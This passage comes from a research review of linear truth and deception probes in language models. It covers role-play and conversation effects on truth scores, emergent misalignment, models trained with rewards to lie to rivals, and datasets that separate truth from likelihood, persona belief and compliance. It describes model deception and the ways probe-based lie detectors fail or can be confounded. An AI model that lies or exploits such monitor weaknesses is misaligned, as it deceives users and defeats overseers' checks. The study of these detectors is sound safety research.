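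Suppose that truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along the first coordinate, and persona moves it up or down along the second. A truth probe with the direction (0.985, 0.17) has a cosine of only 0.17 with the persona direction, (0, 1), which is an angle of about 80 degrees. The probe's accuracy depends on how much persona varies:

| Persona moves the activation by | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | AUROC | Cosine weighted by variance |
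|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 1.3 and 0.6 | −0.6 and −1.3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ±10 | 2.7 and −0.7 | 0.7 and −2.7 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In the second row, persona affects the score more than truth does, although the angle is the same. The last column uses the weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues found predicts transfer between truth probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) extends that comparison to eight experimental conditions across several models, layers and kinds of concept. In all eight, AUROC rose almost linearly with the weighted cosine and was much more weakly related to the ordinary cosine.

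High cosines can also mislead, since they may come from a shared component, as in the example of the two styles. *GEMS* removes the overlap by subtracting from each direction the part that lies along the others. This turns (2, 0, 1) into (0.4, −0.8, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 1, 0). The new direction gives texts a lower score for having the first style's own component. Because the subtraction creates the right angle, the angle is not evidence that the model represents the two styles independently.

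Angles between vectors also don't reliably predict what steering will do. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.601 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", but steering with the first changed nervousness much more than carelessness. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) found nearly perpendicular directions that had similar effects. Their sycophancy direction, computed from about 2,000 questions with sycophantic and honest answers, had cosines between −0.17 and 0.17 with Lu and colleagues' vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate.

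Each test question gave a user's opinion on a philosophical issue, and the model had to choose between two positions. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log probability of the answer that matched the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. On average, the role vectors reduced this difference 68% as much as the sycophancy direction did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen.

The Gemma result is more reliable than the Qwen result, even though its percentage is lower. Random vectors of the same length barely affected sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen they reduced it by 0.76 on average, and their effects varied widely. The role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors in Gemma, but only 1.0 to 1.7 in Qwen, so part of the Qwen effect may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Kelkar and colleagues point out that even a real effect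 would not prove that the role vectors and the sycophancy direction work through separate mechanisms, because later layers could turn two perpendicular changes into the same change in behaviour.

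## What happens to the truth score when the model plays a role?

A model's character strongly affects its activations, so a change of character might also change a truth probe's score. For example, a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when playing Aristotle. The claim's score should stay the same if the probe tracks the model's default belief, but drop under the Aristotle persona if the probe tracks the persona's view.

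Two studies from 2026 appear to give opposite answers. Lampinen and colleagues found that a few turns of conversation can give false answers higher truth scores than true ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black, found that models could speak fluently as Darwin or Machiavelli with little change in the truth scores of those characters' mistaken claims.

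### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They assembled yes-or-no questions about basic science, with "yes" correct for half of them. They placed each possible answer in the model's turn, recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", and fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, the margin for a set of questions is

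margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The factual answer is "No". If "No" scores +3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" instead scores −1 and "Yes" scores +2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means that, on average, false answers score higher than true ones.

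The opposite-day prompt contained an instruction to invert every answer, followed by two inverted examples, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The margin shrank sharply after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction fitted to ethical questions also flipped. Qwen3 14B showed both flips, with more noise.

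A probe for the expected answer would behave like this. For their later experiments, Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, with labels that still followed the facts. This rules out a probe that only detects whether an answer complies with the opposite-day instruction, but the probe could still be detecting something other than truth. Jayabahu points out that in the ally-and-rival game, adding truth-labelled rival trials likewise rules out the prescribed answer but doesn't determine a unique direction.

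In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models a similar instruction, to be dishonest and assess statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Probes at the last token before the answer could predict whether the model would say "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the model's output, so the probes would succeed even if the model represented only its coming reply and no longer the fact.

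Long and colleagues also split the activations into many sparsely active features. The dishonest instruction changed these features most between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, while the honest and neutral instructions produced nearly the same ones. Some of that change may reflect words such as "dishonest" in the prompt.

### Two replayed conversations

For their main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues used one published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither. The researchers placed them in its context as though it had, and measured the margin at different points for general questions and for questions on the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

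The margin for general questions stayed about the same in both conversations. The margin for questions on the topic became negative, even though the training data now included opposite day. A general failure of the probe doesn't explain this inversion, because Lampinen and colleagues had chosen the layer where the probe best classified general questions across all the contexts, including these conversations. The inversion appeared at nearly every layer where they could decode factuality, starting about a third of the way through the model.

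The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern. The table gives its accuracy on each set of questions.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

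After the two conversations, the margin was positive for general facts, which the model still answered correctly, and negative for the topics it mostly got wrong. The probe may therefore detect whether an answer is the one the model would give at that point in the conversation. Training the probe on opposite day guards against this for only one kind of prompt.

The labels are also a problem because they count denial of subjective experiences as the factual answer, and whether language models have such experiences is disputed. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

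### Persuaded or playing a part?

When a truth score flips during a conversation, Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is a better explanation than a change in what the model treats as true. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one asserting that it is conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. We would expect a model to change sides with every reply if it were playing both parts, but not if an argument had persuaded it.

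The shift was also partly reversible. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model that it had been undergoing evaluation and asking it to review its responses, followed by a reply that criticised those responses. This exchange moved the margin for chakras questions much of the way back, although it stayed negative. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, but accuracy on them remained at 94.8%.

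Stories had much less effect than conversations. The user asked for a story, and the model's turn contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the tested model, changed it somewhat more. The claims in a story come from an obviously fictional narrator or character, whereas those in the conversations come directly from the model's side.

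The flip occurred in replayed conversations as well as in one that Gemma had taken part in, which Lampinen and colleagues also count as evidence for role-play. This evidence is weaker, because a model that changed its assessment in response to what it read could also show the flip in both cases.

The flips in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma were similar to those in the 27B model but somewhat weaker, and the 4B model showed little change. The smallest model may be less likely to take on a role, or just worse at using a long context. Lampinen and colleagues could not extend the conversation tests to Qwen3 14B, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without context.

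They also tried CCS, which finds a direction without labels. They kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly without a conversation. After a conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on general facts, so CCS was less stable than the labelled probe.

### Steering that reverses its effect

Changing the activation at the answer token cannot show whether the truth score influences the answer, because the model has already given it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". With no conversation in the context, adding this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma answer "no" more often, but after the consciousness conversation it still pushed the answers towards "yes".

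Lampinen and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the model's representations change with context. But the direction may have kept its meaning while the model used it differently. They had also fitted the direction on opposite-day prompts, so it should represent "the true answer is yes" more than "the next word is yes". A model playing a character who contradicts the facts would respond to a stronger signal by answering "no". Gemma's answers about chakras had inverted completely and its answers about consciousness only partly, which could be why the steering effect reversed only for chakras. This is conjecture, and because the steering used a different direction at a different token, the steering results can't establish what the truth score was measuring.

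### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black needed characters whose false beliefs are well documented. They chose ten historical figures, including Ada Lovelace, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, they generated 120 statements in each of several categories. Four of these categories cross what is true today with what the character would accept, as in these examples for Darwin:

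| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through a luminiferous aether | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two categories of false statements, which cover matched topics. Before any role-play, their average truth scores were nearly the same. If the score later rises only for the falsehoods Darwin believed, the character must have affected it.

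Sturgeon and colleagues induced the characters in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never give the name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice;
- Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview and then on self-descriptions in that character.

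Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning, so a small change in the truth score would not mean that the role-play had failed. With the 32 biographical answers, it identified itself as the character only half the time.

The researchers trained their probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and read it at the end of each new statement, which they placed in the user's turn. They then put the scores on a common scale:

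calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A typical false training statement scores 0 on this scale and a typical true one scores 1. Persona fine-tuning raised the score of falsehoods that the characters believed by 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. After fine-tuning, these falsehoods averaged 0.43 on Llama, compared with 0.86 for truths that the characters would have accepted.

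Open Character Training had a larger effect, reported as 0.124. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05, because 0.05 is the change for believed falsehoods alone, while 0.124 is the change for believed falsehoods minus the change for rejected ones. By the second measure, the effect at layer 56 was about −0.03 for fine-tuning and +0.20 for character training. Layer 56 is also more trustworthy than layer 30, where the 0.124 was measured. The probe was trained on raw text statements, and when Sturgeon and colleagues put such statements into a chat format, it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

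Even at layer 56, the result for character training depends heavily on the choice of probe. It is only 0.04 with the original model's probe and calibration, but 0.39 with the same direction and true and false averages taken from the trained model. All three figures are positive, so character training probably does move the scores towards the character's view, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Character training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected, while prompting, biographical answers and fine-tuning did not.

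### Why the protection gap is so large

The same study reports a "protection gap" of +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, which seems hard to reconcile with a lift of 0.05. The gap is the change in the probe's raw score for falsehoods the character believed, minus the change for falsehoods it would have rejected. The next table shows where such gaps come from, using the changes in raw scores at layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues broke them down by category.

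| Statements | System prompt | Fine-tuning | 32 biographical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, character believes | −0.91 | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| False, character rejects | −1.88 | −1.67 | −1.38 |
| True, character accepts | −1.61 | −1.00 | −1.84 |
| Simple truths of any era | −2.38 | −2.55 | −3.26 |
| Protection gap | +0.97 | +1.60 | +0.88 |

Every score fell, including those of plain truths. The scores of falsehoods that the characters believed fell least, which is why the gap is positive. At layer 56 the gaps were +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.46 for the biographical answers.

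Protection gaps can also look large in raw units even with almost no movement towards "true". If true and false training statements are 20 units apart, a one-unit gap is only a twentieth of that distance. On Qwen 3 8B, the gap after 32 biographical answers was +1.18 in raw units but only +0.03 on the calibrated scale.

Role-play seems to have some selective effect, since the raw gap from fine-tuning was positive for all 15 characters. On Llama at layer 30, though, much of the gap apparently comes from historical context in general. The right character's answers produced a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for biographical answers drawn from the other characters and about 0.35 for ordinary encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

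Sturgeon and colleagues argue that the probe isn't simply detecting what the character would say. They trained another probe to distinguish believed from rejected falsehoods. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. A low cosine alone doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated. Better evidence for their argument is that removing the second direction from the character-trained models' activations left 61% of the calibrated gap on Llama and 78% on Qwen.

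### Defending a claim under challenge

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the models would stand by the false claims. They placed a claim in the model's turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama, with the lifts for comparison:

| | Persona fine-tuning | Open Character Training | Emergent misalignment |
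|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the false claim | 14.2% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Reasons from it | 34.5% | 70.1% | 82% |
| Reported lift in truth score | 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.28 |

The fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the aether without leaving the role, explaining that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The model might have been acting out the prompt, which describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, but modesty doesn't explain the whole pattern. Across all the characters, the fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements that the characters would have accepted, and only 0.5% of the falsehoods they would have rejected.

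The truth scores are only loosely connected to this behaviour. Character training produced more defences than emergent misalignment did, but a smaller lift in truth scores. The fine-tuned models were more likely to defend individual statements with higher probe scores, with an average correlation of 0.21. That analysis used layer 30, where the probe's reliability in chat format is doubtful.

### Emergent misalignment

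Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that can result from training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models trained on harmful medical advice, including a Llama that then gave misaligned answers to 6% of unrelated open-ended questions. They scored false statements in 13 categories, most of them unrelated to medicine. The lift of 0.28 on Llama is the average for denial of historical atrocities (0.29) and praise for those responsible (0.27). Scores rose by 0.16 for conspiracy theories and by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. Atrocity denial also had the largest rise in two Qwen models.

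Training also rotated the truth direction. On Llama, the cosine between the probe directions before and after training was 0.58, compared with 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. To check whether the change in direction had created the lift, the researchers applied the original probe and calibration to the misaligned model. The lift for atrocity denial grew from 0.29 to 0.48, so the activations had also moved along the original direction.

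They conclude that role-play selects a character already available to the model, while emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world. The probe results support a difference in degree. A Llama trained on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace had a lift of 0.17, compared with 0.44 for one trained on the same number of examples of bad medical advice. On Qwen 3 8B with 4,000 examples, though, the Lovelace model had the larger lift, 0.07 compared with 0.03. The behavioural results are harder to interpret. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category, including ordinary factual errors whose scores had hardly moved, so they may have become less likely to back down in general.

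If emergent misalignment is a change in the Assistant, as the persona selection model implies, the truth score might change with the Assistant's views but change little when the model plays a temporary role. This would fit Sturgeon and colleagues' results, but they did not test it.

In the more recent *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) complicate the connection between misalignment and the truth score. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent facts it had already learned, one at a time. To produce the training answers, they either instructed the model to assert the false fact or described a coherent world in which it was true. They removed the instruction or description before training, then compared the probe's scores for the true and false versions.

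All the trained models asserted the false fact. Those in which the true version still scored well above the false one became the most misaligned on unrelated questions. The correlation between this gap and misalignment was 0.96, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. Describing a coherent world usually made the false version score higher than the true one. For 11 of the 12 facts, it also caused less misalignment than the instruction did.

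Sturgeon and colleagues found misalignment together with higher truth scores for falsehoods, but they mostly scored claims unrelated to the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact that they had trained the model to deny, so the two results may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. Training a model to assert what it still represents as false might make its character more dishonest, which could raise the scores of other falsehoods. No experiment has yet tracked both kinds of statement in the same model.

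In another experiment, *Knowingly Wrong* trained models on increasingly wrong answers to mathematics questions, and misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. As the training answers got more wrong, the probe became worse at separating the kind of wrong answer the models were trained on from the truth, both in mathematics and in three other subjects. The models still preferred the true answers in multiple-choice questions. This result also counts against a simple rule, because greater misalignment went with a weaker truth signal here but a stronger one in the experiment on single facts.

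### Why did one score flip and the other hold?

The studies by Lampinen's and Sturgeon's groups differ in many ways at once:

| | Replayed conversations | Historical characters |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Claim appears in | The model's turn | The user's turn |
| Token probed | "Yes" or "No" | Last token of the statement |
| Comparison | True and false answers to the same question | Believed and rejected falsehoods |
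| Context | The model's side asserts related claims | A character, set by a prompt or by training |

Model size probably doesn't explain this difference. Larger Gemma models flipped more, so if the same trend held across model families, Llama 3.3 70B should have changed more than Gemma 3 27B.

Calibration cannot explain the flip either. If a conversation adds the same amount c to every score, each question contributes (φ⁺ + c) − (φ⁻ + c) to the margin, where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the scores of the factual and non-factual answers, and c cancels. If the conversation raises only the "Yes" answers, the effect cancels across a question set where half the correct answers are "yes". Rescaling the scores changes the size of the margin but not its sign. Calibration does explain much of the difference between +0.93 and 0.05 within Sturgeon and colleagues' results.

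Whether the claim appears in the user's or the model's turn could matter more. An answer in the model's turn is part of the role it is playing, but the model isn't committed to anything when a user mentions the aether. The argument between two copies of a model suggests that the score depends on who is speaking. Sturgeon and colleagues write that their results do not change significantly when they put the statements in the model's turn, but the appendix they cite for this describes other checks on the probe. Lampinen and colleagues did not try the user's turn, so this explanation is still conjecture.

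The choice of token affects truth probes in general. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on conversations containing a true or false statement by the assistant. Probes trained on single statements worked well when the conversation ended with the assistant's statement, but poorly when small talk followed it and the researchers probed the last token. Ending every conversation with a request to consider whether it contained lies largely fixed the problem. A request to count letters helped less, but it did help, so part of the benefit came from giving all the conversations the same ending. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format, so a shifted threshold cannot explain these failures.

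Which token the probe reads also matters in role-play. When von Klinski and colleagues had models state falsehoods in character, a truth probe's performance rose from 0.628, not far above chance, at the statement's last token to 0.900 at the token that ends the turn. Lampinen and colleagues' probe reads the answer word itself, so the truth might be decodable again one token later, but nobody has checked this on the replayed conversations.

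The questions are probably part of the explanation. The answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who is answering, so "yes" is correct in the role of a conscious character. Sturgeon and colleagues excluded first-person statements, and the aether does not exist whoever is speaking. The truth score may also depend more on the speaker when the question is disputed. *Persona Perspectives* found differences between political personas on controversial statements. The choice of layer did not favour these differences, because it depended only on accuracy for ordinary statements, but one of the significant shifts, for conservative-side statements in Gemma 3 4B, went in the unexpected direction. Neither self-reference nor controversy easily explains the chakras result, for which Lampinen and colleagues deliberately chose a less ambiguous topic.

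The most plausible remaining difference is what the model's earlier turns contain. In the chakras conversation, they include a series of unusual claims before the questions about those claims. The prompt for Darwin describes his manner and the limits of his knowledge but does not mention the aether. The fine-tuning examples include questions about who he is and which smells bring back memories. For the probe, the aether may therefore be more like one of Lampinen and colleagues' general questions, whose scores also stayed roughly the same. If so, the studies largely agree, and a role changes the score mainly for claims that the character has already taken a position on. A direct test would be to have Darwin argue for the aether over several turns and then score claims about it in both the user's turn and his own.

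## How can an experiment tell truth from what goes along with it?

In most of the experiments so far, the true answer was usually also the more likely one, the one the prompt called for and the one in the model's normal style. An experiment can show which of these properties a probe detects only if it includes answers that have some of them but not others. Several recent studies build their tests around such answers.

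### An ally and a rival

The simplest of these tests is Jayabahu's game, in which a model should tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. The system prompt states the bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The model answers with a letter, using a code in the prompt (such as K for 1 and L for 0). The code changes on every trial, so a probe that detected only the letter the model was about to give would not predict the bit.

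| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

On ally trials, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to one. To see why, let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe, it has an AUROC of

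P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. As a probe for the prescribed answer, it therefore has an AUROC of

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁)

The two expressions add up to one, because s₁ must be higher than, lower than or equal to s₀. For example, suppose two trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in one of the four possible pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The trial with bit 0 scores higher in the other three, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

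This result follows from the labels alone and holds for any model. A truth probe that actually detects the prescribed answer should therefore have an AUROC near 0. Jayabahu mentions two earlier studies in which deception probes scored about 0.37, but does not claim that aliasing was the cause.

### Training on both kinds of trial

The obvious remedy is to add rival trials to the training data and label them with the true bit. Jayabahu compared probes trained on this mix with probes trained only on ally trials, in several models. Some of the models had learned the game through rewards for lying to rivals, and others were only told to lie to them. The table gives the AUROC for truth on rival trials at the final layer.

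| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

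The first row is an average over three training runs. In all of these models, the true bit was still decodable when the model was about to lie.

The models in the last two rows had learned to give every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time by chance, so they appeared to lie only some of the time. A probe that followed the prescribed answer, which was still the opposite of the truth, would have scored near 0, and one that followed the model's own answer would have scored about 0.5. The ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, so they mostly tracked truth in these models. The same training recipe can evidently produce a truth probe in one model and something close to its opposite in another.

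The mixed probe cannot succeed by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and role can reproduce that rule.

Even the ally-only probes worked at earlier layers. In the reward-trained Gemma, they ranked rival trials correctly up to layer 16 of 42 and began to fail at around layer 24. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 13 = 48.

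Mallen and colleagues trained probes in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's, using only examples where Alice and Bob disagree. They noticed the same ambiguity, that a probe could be tracking either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions usually still matched the correct answer, while in later layers they sometimes matched Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, or 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

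Jayabahu trained the mixed probes on about 700 examples and the ally-only probes on about 350, and did not compare them at equal training sizes. The result shows that the bit is decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt.

In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit from two numbers. For example, queue P might hold 74 items and queue Q 21, and the bit is 1 only if P holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma, a mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then reached 1.000, whereas it could decode a stated bit by layer 4. This is some evidence against simple copying. But this model lied to rivals on only 54.5% of trials and answered correctly on 73.3% of ally trials. Jayabahu's attempts to train reliable liars on this version all failed.

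Mixed training requires labelled lies, and someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may not have any.

### One probe for all conditions, or a new one for each?

Researchers often compare prompts or models by training a new probe for each. To test this practice, Jayabahu gave 15 instructions about rivals to Llama-3.1-8B. The mildest was to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strictest was to lie on every request.

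Probes trained only on ally trials, one for each instruction, had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. When Jayabahu trained one probe under a reference instruction and applied it unchanged to the other 14, its AUROCs were between 0.875 and 1.000, so the low scores don't show that some instructions reverse the model's representation of truth. Under the strictest instruction, the probe trained on that instruction scored 0.080 on rival trials and the reference probe scored 0.986, although both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread either. Two instructions made it lie on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but the probes trained on them scored 0.998 and 0.080.

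A frozen probe is not always the better choice, though. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on the stated bit to the version where the model has to infer it, they had AUROCs as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe only tests whether one direction keeps working, so a refitted probe is needed to test whether any direction would. The frozen probe's failure here also suggests that the direction for a stated bit is not a general truth direction.

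### When an instruction stands in for a lie

Aliasing can also be partial. Researchers train many deception probes on text that follows an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, and they use the instruction as the label. They then use the probes to find lies. How well the label matches actual lying depends on how often the model obeys the instruction.

Suppose both instructions are equally common and the model lies at a rate of d_H when told to be honest and d_D when told to deceive. In the honest half, the instruction matches the behaviour whenever the model doesn't lie. In the deceptive half, it matches whenever the model does. The overall rate of agreement is therefore

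½ [(1 − d_H) + d_D]

In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on what the model did in ½ (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so its labels matched in 100% of trials, and no test on those trials could distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector.

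With more varied wordings of the instructions, Gemma sometimes disobeyed, so Jayabahu could check whether probes for the deceptive instruction distinguished the trials on which it actually lied. Each probe was trained on four wordings and tested on a fifth. Only two of the five tests had enough lies and enough refusals to lie for this comparison. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 in one and 0.080 in the other, where the probe usually scored lies lower than refusals to lie. Because the wording of the instructions can reverse the probe's ranking, the probe cannot serve as a lie detector in this game.

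### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

A secret bit is far simpler than the falsehoods people worry about. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on full sentences that models wrote while playing 15 characters who reject basic facts. Five of the characters could exist today, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fictional or counterfactual worlds, such as a wizard from *Harry Potter* and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Five are historical, such as a Victorian who blames foul air for cholera. Each system prompt describes the character but includes no instructions on how to answer questions.

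To separate truth from the character's view, von Klinski and colleagues compared each answer with the model's default belief, which they based on five answers sampled from the ordinary assistant. They counted any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even when the character would sincerely make it. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a falsehood can harm a user whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

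The dataset includes only the 1,486 questions that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B all answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character. With two answers per question from each model, it contains 8,916 responses. The answers are in the model's own turn, whereas *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* placed its historical characters' claims in the user's turn.

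If each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, every true answer comes after the assistant prompt and every false one after a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the prompt. Shared-persona prefill removes this shortcut by placing both answers after the same character prompt. For the Moon landing question, the assistant's answer and the conspiracy theorist's answer both follow the theorist's prompt. The true answer is then less likely than the false one and departs from the assigned role, so a probe that detects likelihood or compliance should fail.

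### Setting truth against one thing at a time

Shared-persona prefill reverses several properties at once, so when a probe fails, we can't tell which property caused the failure. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made three smaller datasets, each to test one possible confounder.

To make false answers more likely than true ones, they used a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, most of them with wrong answers, the model must answer whether 11 is a prime number. The true answer is "Yes", but the pattern makes "No" more likely. They checked that the false answer was more likely in every example. In their ordinary character data, the true answer was more likely in 83.1% of pairs.

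In the test for persona belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt adds that this describes Nora's view and that she need not give it as her answer. The probe then reads two replies that differ only in the number, 42 or 13.

In one example from the compliance dataset, the system prompt requires an integer in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require parentheses instead, so neither kind of bracket consistently goes with truth.

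The quiz has a weakness similar to that of Jayabahu's game, because each question comes with a "factual assessment" that states the correct answer. A probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches that line, without using anything the model has learned about prime numbers.

### How the probes compared

The table gives selected AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score above 0.5 means the probe tended to rank true answers above false ones.

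| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as raw text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
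| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts and forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the third row was trained on true scientific facts, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Only the instruction differed between the two classes, so a detector of dishonest-sounding prompts would have fitted the training data perfectly. Such a detector would do well when the character prompt accompanies only false answers, but would be useless when it accompanies both true and false ones. The fall from 0.862 to 0.438 would be expected if the probe had mainly learned to detect such prompts.

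A probe can score high in the first column without being robust. On Gemma 3, another probe based on honest and dishonest instructions had the highest score in that column, 0.982, but scored only 0.201 after the shared character prompt.

Prefilled text alone doesn't explain why the probes did worse after the shared character prompt. The model had not written the true answers in character, so they were unusual text for it in that setting. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether this caused the drop by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answers are the unusual ones. The average AUROC on Llama was 0.798, compared with 0.778 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.676 when both followed the character prompt.

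On Llama, all but one of the probes from earlier work scored below 0.5 for truth against compliance. One of these scored 0.393, and the rest were far below 0.5. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in this dataset, so a score of 0.032 for truth is a score of 0.968 for compliance. The remaining probe scored 0.956, but it is no better as a truth detector, because it scored 0.000 on persona belief and its results were generally inverted. The problem also varies with the model, as the probe in the fifth row scored 0.989 for truth against compliance on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4.

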